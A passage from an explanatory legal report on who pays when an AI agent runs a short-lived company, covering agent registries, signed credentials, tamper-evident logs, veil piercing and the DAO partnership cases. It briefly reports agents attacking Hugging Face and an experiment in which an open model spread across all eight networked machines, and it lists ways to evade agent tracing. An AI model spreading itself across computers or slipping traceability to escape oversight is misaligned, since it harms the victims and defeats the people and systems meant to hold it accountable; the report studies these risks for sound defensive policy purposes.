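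Some places have tried to regulate the internal affairs of companies incorporated elsewhere. California applies parts of its corporation law to out-of-state corporations that operate mainly in California. LoPucki thinks this would do little against an AI-run company, because the California rules concern shareholders and directors, who would be nominees, and Delaware's disclosure rules would still apply. Swiss law looks more useful, because if people manage a foreign company from Switzerland, it governs the liability of those who act for the company.

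The European Union limits its members more tightly. In *Centros*, decided in 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a company formed in Britain, even though the company planned to do all its business in Denmark and had avoided Denmark's minimum capital rule by forming abroad. A member state that required a human in control would face a similar argument if it turned away a company from another member state, although it could try to show that the rule protects the public.

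LoPucki concludes that rules against companies without humans cannot work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts them. His own evidence is somewhat more hopeful, because he reports that governments have generally chosen not to regulate companies formed elsewhere, not that they lack the power to. An American state could require every company that registers to trade there, local or not, to have a human with real control. A company would probably challenge this requirement as interference with its internal affairs or with interstate commerce. Congress could remove both objections by setting a national rule, but it has let the states compete for more than a century.

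Hoel and Aguirre have not settled how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another. According to Markovic, they suggest that new international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks. This would avoid much of the difficulty, because a company can more easily choose its home state than operate without a bank. ("Whether ownership registers find the person in control" examines how well banks' checks work.) A bank could also act early enough to catch the 21-day company, by asking for the responsible human before the company took its first order. A state that discovered an unregistered seller in the fourth week would be too late.

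## The view that AI agents should be registered and traced to a person

A founder can close one company, open another within days and keep using the same AI agent. Some scholars would therefore register the agent as well as the company, and link it to its deployer, the person or firm that sets it to work. If one person deployed the agents of a hundred copies of the 21-day company, the register would connect the companies even though each had its own name and certificate. It could also show whether the supplier that received $55,000 used an agent with the same deployer.

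An agent can be as short-lived as the company it runs. Copying software costs less than Delaware's $730 in state charges, so a founder could use a new agent for each new company. The register therefore helps only if it reliably links each agent to its deployer.

Investigators eventually traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that a deployer who hides their link to an agent could leave victims with no recourse. Most safety research tries to change how an agent behaves, but Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents also need external systems, including protocols that tie an agent to its user. Even a well-trained agent can harm someone, and that person needs to know whose agent it was.

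### Werbach's three tiers

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, models his scheme for registering AI agents on company law. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) argues that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the accountability gap alone because they assume that someone can identify the responsible person, trace the cause, establish who gave authority and find money to pay. Registering an agent would create a new "legal-governance object", just as filing a certificate creates an LLC. The scheme has three tiers, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists what the middle tier would record.

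| Tier | What it records or requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier | Makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy | Gives legal protections as a reward for registering |
| Full | A surety bond and a contract for resolving disputes | Provides money and a procedure for claims |

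A surety bond is a promise to pay claims up to a fixed sum if the registrant does not. The deployer would post it through a smart contract. The dispute agreement would be a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. The American Arbitration Association, which sells dispute resolution, similarly argues that a system for agent payments is incomplete without a way to resolve problems. The dispute agreement could bind the battery buyers if they accepted it at checkout, but not the injured bystander, who never agreed to it.

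Werbach proposes limited liability as the incentive to register. That is a weak incentive for someone who can already get limited liability by forming an LLC for $110. It would be much stronger if the protection also covered the deployer's own carelessness, but then the bystander would lose the negligence claim against the founder.

If the founder of the 21-day company had posted a $50,000 bond, claimants would share $54,270, including the $4,270 left in the company. The bystander would receive about $41,700 and each buyer about $31. Without the scheme, they would receive only $3,285 and $2.46 if the founder had vanished or had no money. But if the founder were solvent and easy to find, the bystander might have recovered the full $200,000 without it. A legislature could avoid this loss by protecting deployers only from claims that do not depend on their own fault.

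The sanction is loss of protection. Werbach uses veil piercing as the backstop, so a deployer who abused the scheme could have to pay claims personally. This threatens only deployers who have assets and whom a claimant can find. ("Whether capital rules, insurance and fines deter disposable companies" considers whether bonds change behaviour.)

Werbach also expects the records to help insurers price the risk of each agent. Businesses that wanted insurance would then have a reason to register, and the system could grow without a government mandate. Established firms might well register for this reason, but a founder who plans to close the company on day 21 has little reason to buy insurance.

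### Instructions signed by a legal person

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed in November 2026, would check an agent's actions before they happen:

1. A legal person registers the agent and accepts responsibility for it.
2. That person signs the agent's instructions, which pair ordinary legal wording with rules that software can test.
3. Before each significant action, separate software compares the action with the instructions. It can allow the action, deny it, ask the responsible person, or forward the question to the system that holds the agent's full legal record.
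4. When two organizations' agents deal with each other, each side runs its own check and signs a record of the result.

Under Werbach's scheme, the consequences come after an agent departs from its registered function, while AULA is supposed to block the departure. A careful battery seller could tell the agent to take no order without confirmed stock and to ask a human before paying anyone more than $10,000. The second instruction would have held up the $55,000 payment.

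A dishonest founder would sign looser instructions, but the signed version would still help buyers by showing what the founder had allowed. Rules that software can test also miss a great deal. The paper concedes that a spending limit and a list of approved customers would not catch a misleading price, though a human or a second model could review such cases.

AULA is a design that its supporters have yet to test at scale. The paper calls its method for keeping copied agents inside the system "conceptual" and leaves its cost and effectiveness to future simulations. The paper also invites governments and companies to commercial talks, so it is partly a sales document.

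### How the tracing would work

The first part is an identifier. At an August 2026 workshop, 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry and regulators designed one that works like a license plate. According to Hadfield and colleagues, an agent would register with a third party, which would know its principal, the legal person it acts for. A customer would see only a number, but could ask the third party to trace it to the principal if something went wrong.

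The second part is a signed credential. The deployer uses a secret digital key to sign a statement such as "this agent acts for me and may spend $5,000 before June 30". Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't prove that the holder gave a real name, so the registry has to check the deployer's identity before issuing anything.

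The third part is a log of actions. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of the previous one. If *e*<sub>n</sub> is the new entry and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint, then:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

Changing an old log entry changes every later fingerprint. The method cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. Someone outside the company also has to keep a copy of the log, or the founder can delete it along with the company's other records.

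The last part is revocation, in which the deployer or registry cancels the credential. Under AULA, this also cancels any credentials the agent has passed to its helpers. The software can keep running after revocation, so revocation works only if banks, shops and other agents check for updates and stop accepting it. A deployer who has presented an agent as authorised can also remain legally bound to customers who have not heard that the authority has ended.

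Finance already uses a similar identifier for companies. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the firms behind trades. Its digital version, the verifiable LEI, lets a company prove its identity with a signed credential and issue further credentials to people who act for it, such as a finance director. A company could also issue one to an AI agent. But the LEI records a company's parent companies, not the human who ultimately owns it. After day 21, even an accurate LEI for the 21-day company would identify a company that no longer existed.

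### What exists in 2026

Businesses can already use several of these parts. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, Agent2Agent lets agents message each other, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps organizations manage the identities of their own agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, such systems can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. No national digital identity scheme in force covers agents, though a Vietnamese draft law would let software have an electronic identity linked to its owner.

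A public registry is still at the proposal stage. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, copies the structure of the domain name system. One authority would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases, and registrars would check each agent's hardware and issue its credentials. An agent without a hardware check would start at a lower level of trust, which seems right for a company that opened last week.

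In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act (The Regulatory Review, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Providers of consumer agents would register with the FTC and certify that they meet duties on privacy, security and data use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large platforms would have to let registered agents work on them. Registration would therefore give providers access to customers' accounts on those platforms, but not limited liability. The bill also calls for technical standards on limited and revocable credentials, real-time revocation and records of what agents do (DLA Piper, 2026).

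The bill would probably not cover the agent behind the 21-day company, because that agent sells for a business and does not act for a consumer. The bill would also register an agent's provider, which may be a software firm with thousands of customers.

### Tracing the 21-day company

If the system worked, a buyer's payment record would include the agent's identifier. The registry would match the identifier to a deployer, whose entry would lead to a human. The bystander has no payment record, so would have to start with whoever bought the battery pack.

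| What happens | Link that breaks | What a claimant can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a registered copy | None | The copy's entry leads back to the deployer |
| An unregistered copy uses the original's credential | Payment to agent | The deployer, but not which copy acted |
| The founder replaces the agent's model | Agent to deployer, if the entry covers only the old model | The deployer's name, though the founder can dispute responsibility |
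| The agent runs on open weights and never registers | Payment to agent | Who received the money, if the bank knows |
| The LLC registers as the deployer | Deployer to human | The name of a cancelled company |
| A nominee registers as the deployer | Deployer to human | The nominee's name |

AULA attributes an agent's actions to its registered entry only while the agent's software matches the version on record, and it rechecks the match before each decision. Anyone using AULA's checks should therefore refuse an agent whose model has been swapped. But if a shop or bank skipped the checks, the founder could argue that the registered agent had not made the sales. A simpler rule would hold the deployer responsible for everything an agent does under the credential until the deployer cancels the credential or reports it stolen.

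Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download one and run it without the developer's help. The developer may not know who the user is and can't withdraw the copy. If an agent running on such a model is unregistered, the buyers have no registry entry to search and would have to trace the money through the bank.

The easiest way to defeat the system is for the founder to register the agent to the 21-day company itself, which requires no technical skill. AULA allows the responsible legal person to be a corporation, and the workshop's design also requires only a "legal person". The buyers would trace their payments to the agent and the agent to the LLC, whose name they already knew. To help them, the register would have to require that every agent be traceable to a human, and it would then have the same problem with paid figureheads as a register of companies.

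Even a complete chain does not recover the money. The registry could still identify the founder a year later, but the supplier might have spent the $55,000 by then.

### What counts as one agent

The battery business might use one agent to run the shop and several short-lived helpers to write listings, answer customers and pay bills. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can follow agents as they copy, split and merge, whether they last "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

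Registering the underlying model would be too broad, because millions of unrelated customers may use the same one. Registering every running copy would produce a great many entries, since an agent that started 50 helpers a day would add 1,050 in 21 days. AULA registers every copy but places each new one under the agent that created it. A helper can never have more authority than its creator, and the deployer remains responsible after the helper no longer exists. When an agent hands work to an existing agent, the second agent receives a limited credential instead of a new entry.

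In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell suggests a cheaper arrangement in which a company with 100,000 agents would not license each one. Agents that negotiate with outsiders or handle large transactions would operate under a single corporate license, and those that fill in forms or help fix code would need no license. This would suit the buyers, who need to know which business deployed the agent but have little reason to care which copy took their order.

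A regulator might need more detail than one entry per business, because revoking that entry over one faulty agent would stop all the others. The theory behind the A-corp also requires separating agents with different goals so that a penalty deters the right ones. A register could use one entry per deployer for compensation and keep more detailed records in a log that investigators can request.

Under any of these rules, if two deployers' agents merge and then cause harm, the register can list both as parents, but a court would still have to divide responsibility between the deployers.

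### Refusing agents that do not register

As with the A-corp, the people most likely to cheat customers are the least likely to register voluntarily, so a register depends on banks, marketplaces and hosting firms refusing unregistered agents. An agent that cannot open an account or receive payment would have trouble running a battery shop.

Registration would not contain every agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Registration would not stop such an agent from taking over computers, but it could stop the agent from buying from or selling to businesses that check for registration. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on how many agents register, and that the task becomes harder the longer unregistered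 agents spread.

Businesses also have to recognise an agent before they can refuse an unregistered one. A founder could open a bank account in person, pass the identity check and give the agent the password. The bank would then know the founder's name, so the missing registration would matter less, unless the founder had sent a nominee. ("Whether ownership registers find the person in control" examines these checks.) Stricter tests would burden ordinary customers by making them prove they were not AI.

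The workshop's design leaves each business or customer to decide how much to check. Someone buying a $150 battery pack is unlikely to check a registry. The firm that processes the payments is better placed to do so, since one check would cover all 400 orders. It may also have a financial reason to check, because it can end up paying the refunds if buyers dispute their card payments after the seller has gone.

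If banks refuse too many agents, some deployers will move to cryptocurrency, where nobody has to show identification. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their models not to use cryptocurrency without explicit human instruction. That could work for models that developers control, but someone running an open-weight model can remove the restriction with further training.

To protect privacy, AULA keeps names out of the public record, since a public list of everyone's agents could reveal where people shop and whom businesses deal with. The workshop's "pairwise" identifiers can give an agent a different number for each customer, which prevents companies from combining their records to follow someone. But 400 buyers might then hold 400 different numbers for the same agent, and they could learn only from the registry that they had dealt with one seller. A neutral third party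 could hold the names and release them through legal process, provided it kept them for longer than the company lasted.

Registries may have little reason to check names carefully. Dyson, who once chaired ICANN, the body that oversees internet domain names, recalls in *A critical and timely question* that ICANN leaves the details of registrants' identities to each registry. If agent registries also compete for customers, the ones that check identities least may attract the deployers whom claimants most need to find.

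## When courts make owners pay a company's debts

Even if a register named the founder of the 21-day company, limited liability would leave the debts with the company. Unless the founder also committed a wrong personally (see "The view that existing law already reaches the people behind the company"), claimants can reach the founder's own money only if a court pierces the veil. Piercing makes the owner owe the whole judgment, so the bystander could collect all $200,000 from a founder who had it.

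American courts generally make owners pay a company's debts only if the owner and the company operated as one and keeping them legally separate would lead to fraud or injustice.

### Unity and injustice

Like the 21-day company, LHC Communications was a Delaware LLC that started with very little money. Its only member, Laurence Zimmerman, put in at most $20,100 to start, according to Kearse (2008) in *NetJets Aviation, Inc. v. LHC Communications, LLC*. He then moved money in and out as he liked, making about 60 transfers in each direction over two and a half years. In 2000 the company failed to pay $340,840 for private flights but bought him a Bentley for $350,000. When its only consulting client paid it about $675,000, he withdrew at least that much the same day.

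A jury could find from Zimmerman's withdrawals that he treated the company's bank account as his own, which would prove unity. The trial judge had ruled that the same withdrawals could not also prove injustice. Kearse disagreed, but held that the unpaid debt alone was not enough, because otherwise every unpaid creditor would satisfy the injustice part of the test. The appeal court sent the case to trial without deciding whether Zimmerman owed the money.

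Judges usually consider whether the owner mixed personal and company funds, gave the company too little capital, ignored formalities such as keeping records, or siphoned money out. They also consider whether the company was solvent and whether it was a front. In Delaware, no single factor is enough to make the owner pay.

Chapman (1991), in *Kinney Shoe Corporation v. Polan*, reproduces a West Virginia list of 19 factors for deciding when owners must pay a company's debts, but only a few decided the case. Lincoln Polan formed two companies, Industrial Realty and Polan Industries, and kept his assets in the second. Industrial Realty rented a factory building from Kinney and sublet part of it to Polan Industries. Industrial Realty had no capital, bank account, officers or minutes. Polan made the first rent payment himself, and no one paid Kinney rent after that.

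Kinney won $166,400 from Industrial and then sued its owner, Polan. The trial judge thought Kinney had accepted the risk of dealing with an empty company. The appeal court reversed and made Polan pay, summing up his position as "nothing in, nothing out, no protection". The company's thin capital was decisive, but Polan had also ignored every formality and placed the empty company between his own assets and Kinney.

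### How the tests differ

Delaware courts pierce the corporate veil only in exceptional cases, though judges disagree about how exceptional a case must be. In a dispute over a Casablanca hotel, a management company called Woodman stopped paying rent and was ordered in arbitration to pay about $55 million. The hotel's owner sued Starman, which sat three levels above Woodman in the corporate group. Bibas (2023), in *Compagnie des Grands Hotels d'Afrique S.A. v. Starman Hotel Holdings LLC*, ruled for Starman because Woodman's failure as a business was not an abuse of the corporate form.

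An appeal court reversed him a year later. Krause (2024), in *Compagnie des Grands Hôtels d'Afrique S.A. v. Starwood Capital Group Global I*, noted that Woodman had made at least one payment after it became insolvent, which spared another Starman subsidiary a penalty, although the arbitrators had forbidden such payments. A jury might therefore find siphoning, which might also show injustice. Judge Matey dissented because he read Delaware law as requiring proof that Woodman existed only as a vehicle for fraud. The majority's opinion does not bind later courts, so a founder whose company shipped some working battery packs could still rely on Matey's reading.

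New York's test comes from Hancock (1993), in *Morris v. Dept. of Taxation*. The owner must have completely dominated the company in the disputed transaction and used that control to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the claimant. Judges disagreed about what counts as a wrong in *Rich v J.A. Madison, LLC* (2025), which a state appeal court decided against a parent company in August 2025. According to *Piercing the corporate veil* (2025), a claimant can satisfy the pleading rules without alleging fraud, by alleging that the owner diverted funds to make the company judgment-proof or dissolved it without adequate reserves. Casemine reports that two judges dissented because they saw only a broken contract.

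In *Cortlandt St. Recovery Corp. v Bonderman* that December, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected a claim over a 2006 refinancing. Three judges who wrote separately stressed the "heavy burden" on claimants, according to New York Appellate Digest's *To Pierce the Corporate Veil the Plaintiff Must Demonstrate* (2025). But the ruling has not stopped claims about diverted money, and a month later the court that had decided *Rich* revived one, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The Allegations in the Complaint Supported “Piercing the Corporate Veil”* (2026).

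California courts give more weight to inadequate capital. In *Minton v. Cavaney*, a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company that had never had substantial assets. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that owners can be personally liable if they provide inadequate capital and take an active part in running the company.

| Law | What the claimant must show | Whether thin capital is enough |
|---|---|---|
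| Delaware | Owner and company operated as one, with fraud or similar injustice | No |
| New York | Complete domination of the transaction, used to commit a fraud or wrong | No |
| California, under *Minton* | An abuse of the corporate privilege | Yes, if the owner took an active part |
| West Virginia, under *Kinney Shoe* | Unity of interest and an unfair result | Only with ignored formalities and basic unfairness |
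| England | The controller used a company to evade an existing duty | No |

New York's test may not help a New York buyer much. In *NetJets*, a federal court in New York applied Delaware law to a Delaware LLC, and a judge would probably apply it to the 21-day company too.

### A taxi fleet split into ten companies

The best-known attempt to limit losses by using many small companies came from New York's taxi business. A cab owned by Seon Cab Corporation, which had only two cabs, hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. Walkovszky alleged that each cab carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance, and that William Carlton held shares in ten such companies that pooled their money, supplies, repairs and garages. The New York Supreme Court's *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958) describes a family that had split 300 taxis among 150 corporations.

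The state's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two. Fuld (1966), in *Walkovszky v Carlton*, explained that if the ten companies were really one business, Walkovszky could collect from all ten, but not from Carlton. To make Carlton pay, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was running the business as his own, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies.

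Fuld thought that a company's lack of capital could not be enough to make its owner liable, because thousands of drivers each owned one cab through a company with the same minimum insurance. He thought the legislature should raise the minimum if it was inadequate. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that Carlton's companies were different because Carlton had deliberately kept them short of capital and taken out their income, although the fleet earned enough to buy more insurance. Keating would have made active shareholders pay when a company serving the public lacked the capital to cover injuries that were certain to happen.

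Walkovszky then rewrote his complaint, and in a later appeal, also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, the judges allowed it to proceed. One judge dissented, believing the new version still lacked facts showing that Carlton ran the business personally.

### England's narrower rule

English courts pierce the veil much less often. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorcing wife wanted houses that belonged to her husband's companies. The UK Supreme Court declined to pierce the veil but awarded her the houses because it found that the companies held them on trust for her husband.

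Lord Sumption distinguished concealment from evasion. When a company conceals who is really acting, a court can always look behind it to find out, and this does not count as piercing the veil. A court can pierce the veil only in cases of evasion, where someone already has a legal duty and deliberately uses a company to escape it. In an older case, a Mr Lipman agreed to sell a property, changed his mind, and transferred it to a company he controlled. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale.

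The founder of the 21-day company owed the buyers nothing before the LLC took their orders. Under the English rule, arranging for a company to incur a debt is not an abuse, so piercing would fail. The concealment principle could still help the buyers reach the $55,000 if they showed that the second company received the money as the founder's nominee.

### What counts of reported cases can show

Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) analysed about 1,600 reported American cases decided up to 1985. Courts pierced the veil, making owners liable for the company's debts, in about 40% of them. They did so more often in contract cases (about 42%) than in tort cases (about 31%), which concern injuries and other civil wrongs. In theory, injured strangers should do better than people with contracts, who had a chance to protect themselves.

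Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) covered 2,908 cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 48% of them. When Oh counted fraud claims separately, the gap between contract and tort cases largely disappeared. The gap Thompson found may therefore have come partly from how he classified cases, so it is weak evidence that judges care less about injured strangers.

These studies count only disputes that reached a written decision, so their success rate of 40% to 48% does not mean that the bystander has almost an even chance. A founder with a weak defence may settle, and a claimant who learns that the founder has no money may never sue. Leaving out such cases could raise or lower the rate, and nobody can correct it without knowing about them.

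Christina Boyd and David Hoffman's *Disputing Limited Liability* (2010) reduces this problem by sampling several hundred federal lawsuits from court filings, including many that ended without a written opinion. The sample still leaves out state lawsuits and claims that nobody files, probably including most of the battery buyers' claims. All three studies also predate AI-run companies.

### When an AI agent makes the decisions

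A founder who leaves the business to an AI agent can argue that the founder and the company never operated as one. This argument is especially useful in New York, where the owner must have completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue. For example, a founder who asked the agent only to sell batteries at a profit can point out that the agent chose the products, wrote the listings and took the orders.

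Owners have always delegated, and delegation did not protect Zimmerman at the summary judgment stage. His finance chief ran much of LHC's daily business and testified that he tried to carry out Zimmerman's wishes, which the court treated as evidence of Zimmerman's control. An AI agent whose only purpose is the founder's profit looks similar to that finance chief, although the battery founder may not have approved any financial decisions, whereas Zimmerman approved them all.

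Delaware also has a narrower theory based on agency law. According to Krause, a parent company can owe its subsidiary's debt if it controlled the particular wrongful act, even if it did not generally dominate the subsidiary. This theory might apply if the founder owned the LLC through another company and that company ordered the $55,000 payment, but it would not apply if the AI agent chose the recipient by itself.

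An owner who leaves the agent alone may be less likely to be held liable, even in states where courts give weight to a company's thin capital. California's rule in *Minton* requires the owner to take an active part in the company, and the West Virginia rule applied in *Kinney Shoe* also concerns active shareholders. The founder of the 21-day company put in no money but could deny taking any part in the company. A founder who checked the agent's work every day would have protected customers better, but would also have given them more evidence of control.

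Formalities will become weaker evidence that a company is separate from its owners. Woodman's minutes and separate accounts counted in Starman's favour, and an agent can produce both at almost no cost. LLCs also have few required formalities. *Piercing The LLC Veil* says courts are still unsure how much a lack of formalities should matter, and MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* argues that LLCs need a different test.

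Thin capital and siphoning are much easier to prove, because they depend on how much money the company had and where it went. If the 21-day company's bank records show $60,000 coming in and $55,000 going to a business the founder owns, the claimants do not need to know how the agent reasoned. They still have to connect the payment to the founder's misuse of the company, but a founder who kept the money would struggle to deny that connection. (Delaware's draft AIC law would make part of the owner's protection depend directly on capital.)

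### When another company is the owner

If another AI-run company owns the 21-day company, a claimant may have to look several levels up to find a human. Three levels separated Woodman from Starman, and Bibas predicted that Delaware courts would not make the claimant pierce each company in turn. He asked instead whether Woodman and Starman had operated as one. Delaware courts had not settled this point when he ruled, and the appeal did not address it.

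Skipping levels of ownership saves work, but if neither the subsidiary nor its parent has assets, the claimant still needs to find a person or company that does. In Bayern's two-company design, each LLC is the other's only member, so piercing the first leads to the second, and piercing the second leads back to the first. A founder who has withdrawn from both may deny being an owner. In *Minton*, Traynor referred to a company's "equitable owners", which gives a claimant some basis for pursuing a founder who gave up membership but kept collecting the profits.

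A sister company is often a better target. Suppose the supplier that received $55,000 belongs to the same founder. A claimant could try to reach its money in two ways:

- **Treat the companies as one business.** Under Fuld's first theory, the claimant would rely on shared money, staff and operations. One AI agent running both companies would be useful evidence. The claimant might not need to identify the founder, but could collect only from the companies.
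- **Go through the founder.** The claimant would first make the founder liable for the LLC's debt, then ask the court to make the supplier liable for the founder's debt. Lawyers call the second step reverse veil piercing.

Delaware first recognised reverse piercing for outside creditors in 2021, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Court of Chancery Endorses Reverse Veil Piercing*. Former shareholders had won a judgment against a holding company that did not pay, and the court let them pursue assets in its subsidiaries, according to Justia's *Manichaean Capital, LLC v. Exela Technologies, Inc*. The court allowed this remedy only in limited circumstances. The battery buyers would need to win twice to use it.

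A series LLC could separate the businesses without forming more companies. Delaware lets one LLC divide itself into series, each with its own assets and debts. A creditor of one series cannot collect from another if the operating agreement provides for the separation, the certificate of formation gives notice of it, and the LLC keeps separate records of each series' assets.

This would make the hundred-copy scheme much cheaper. A hundred separate LLCs would cost $73,000 in state charges, but a hundred ordinary series could share one LLC and pay $730 in total. The founder would give up some secrecy, because every series could be traced to the same certificate.

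Poor records can defeat the separation between series. Keeping a hundred sets of accounts would once have been expensive, but an AI agent could do it cheaply. The agent could also move money among the series whenever one faced a claim, and those transfers would be evidence of siphoning. Courts have decided little about when to disregard the separation, or whether states without series laws must respect it. A bystander injured in one of those states would have a reasonable argument for pursuing the whole LLC.

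### The 21-day company under the Delaware and New York tests

The outcome depends mainly on who owns the second company.

Suppose first that the supplier is independent and charged a fair price. The LLC had far too little capital, but the founder did not siphon off its money. Under Delaware law, the buyers and the bystander would probably both fail to pierce the LLC's veil, because thin capital and unpaid claims do not prove that the founder misused the company.

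New York law would give the buyers a somewhat better case. The LLC closed on day 21 with at most $4,270, when some customers had presumably paid only days earlier and were still waiting for their packs. Under *Rich*, the buyers could allege that the founder closed it without adequate reserves. The founder would reply that nobody complained until day 30, and would deny controlling the agent's sales. The bystander would have a harder time, since *Walkovszky* does not allow piercing merely because a company cannot pay for an injury. But the battery company may have had no insurance, while Carlton's cabs had the insurance the law required.

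Suppose the founder owns the second company and it supplied nothing of value. The LLC owed 400 customers their goods or their money, and the founder moved nearly all of its cash out of reach before closing it. In Delaware, acts intended to leave a company unable to pay a court judgment can meet the requirement of injustice. Those acts, the missing capital and a company that was little more than a front should together be enough to get the claim to trial and give it a good chance there. New York's test would probably lead to the same result if the court accepted that the founder controlled the payment.

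Piercing would then be worth far more to the bystander than returning the $55,000 to the LLC (see "Whether closing a company defeats claims against it"), because the founder would owe the full amount.

The claimants would still face a long lawsuit. According to Casemine, the plaintiffs in *Rich* won $179,660, slightly less than the bystander's loss, with interest from May 2017. The appeal court did not uphold the award until August 2025.

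## What the DAO cases decided about organizations with no legal form

Claimants need veil piercing only when a registered company separates them from its owners. If people run a business together for profit and never register it, American law treats them as a general partnership, and each partner owes all of the partnership's debts. Since 2022, claimants and a federal regulator have used this rule and related ones against DAOs, groups that hold funds and vote through blockchain software. Most of the rulings came before any trial, so they show more about whom a claimant can sue than about how much a claimant can collect.

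### Partners by default

Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California explained that courts applying this rule look for a right to take part in management, a share of profits and losses, and a contribution of money, property or work. Some part in management is nearly essential. A share of the profits is good evidence of a partnership, but a partnership can exist without it.

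Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them. The partner who pays can then ask the others for their shares. Someone who joins later might not be liable for what the partnership did before they joined.

An organization formed under another statute, such as an LLC, is not a partnership. If two people had run the battery shop together without forming the LLC, the bystander could have collected the full $200,000 from whichever of them had it.

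### The bZx handover and the hack

bZx was software for borrowing cryptocurrency and betting on its price. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran it through a company, bZeroX LLC, until August 2021. They then transferred control to a DAO, and the LLC dissolved. Anyone who held the DAO's token could propose changes and vote on them. On a public call about the handover, Kistner said that when regulators asked the project to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

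On November 5, 2021, a hacker emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing malicious software. The software gave the hacker a digital key to customers' funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used, and the hacker stole about $55 million. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that included "debt tokens", which it would gradually buy back. According to the victims, full repayment would take thousands of years.

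Nineteen customers who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Southern District of California to dismiss the case before anyone gathered evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Judge Burns held that the allegations described a partnership of everyone who held the token, because holders could vote on the business and vote to pay themselves from its treasury.

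The defendants objected that this would radically expand partnership law by making every token holder liable without limit. Burns answered that the people behind bZx had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or any other entity with limited liability. That answer is fair to Kistner, who had just given up an LLC, but less fair to someone who bought a few tokens and never voted.

The theory could also hurt the victims, since any who held a token would be a partner and owe the debt too. Burns let the case continue because the complaint did not clearly show that the named plaintiffs held tokens.

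The judge dismissed three defendants for the time being. The complaint did not allege that bZeroX LLC or its sister company held tokens, and bZeroX no longer existed when the hack happened. The third defendant, Bean, was plausibly a partner, but he had too little connection with California for a court there to have jurisdiction over him. Talking to Kistner about the business while Kistner was in California was not enough. Kistner and two investment firms stayed in the case. Both firms denied ever holding the tokens, and one said an unnamed South Korean citizen had invested instead.

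Burns also made an exception to the usual bar on negligence damages for purely financial losses, because he found a "special relationship" between the DAO and its customers. The service was meant for them, bZx had suffered three hacks in 2020, and its creators had told users not to worry about theft. The battery buyers could make a similar argument if the shop had promised that its packs were tested and in stock. He refused to hold the DAO's customers to the website's terms of use because the link to them was in small print at the bottom of the page, below at least 18 other links. An agent that writes its own shop's terms would need to make customers click to accept them.

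### Serving papers through a help chat

The bZx DAO became the Ooki DAO and kept running the same kind of trading service. On September 22, 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for running an unregistered exchange and failing to check its customers' identities. The CFTC named no token holder as a defendant.

A lawsuit cannot proceed until the defendant has received the papers, a step lawyers call service of process. The Ooki DAO had no office, officers or registered agent, so the CFTC put the papers in the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The federal judge in the case approved this in a one-page order on October 3 (Orrick, 2022).

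Four groups then asked him to reconsider, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022), they also argued that using a chat box and a forum was not a reasonable way to notify the token holders who voted.

Orrick rejected both arguments in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The CFTC was suing the token holders as a group for what they did with the digital keys they controlled, which could change the software, suspend trading and move customers' funds. Under California law, a group is an unincorporated association if its members join by consent for a common lawful purpose and use a common name, and if fairness requires a court to recognise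 the group. Orrick found that the token holders met this test and that those who never voted still belonged to the group. He thought fairness required recognising it because the trading service allegedly broke federal law and "someone must be responsible".

He approved the help chat by a process of elimination:

1. Federal courts can use the local state's rules for serving an association.
2. California's first choice is delivery to an officer or an appointed agent, and the DAO had neither.
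3. The next choice is delivery to a member plus a copy mailed to the association's last known address, and the DAO had no address.
4. When no other rule fits, a court can allow any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice".

The CFTC also had evidence that the notice had worked. Soon after it posted the papers, someone wrote in the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next.

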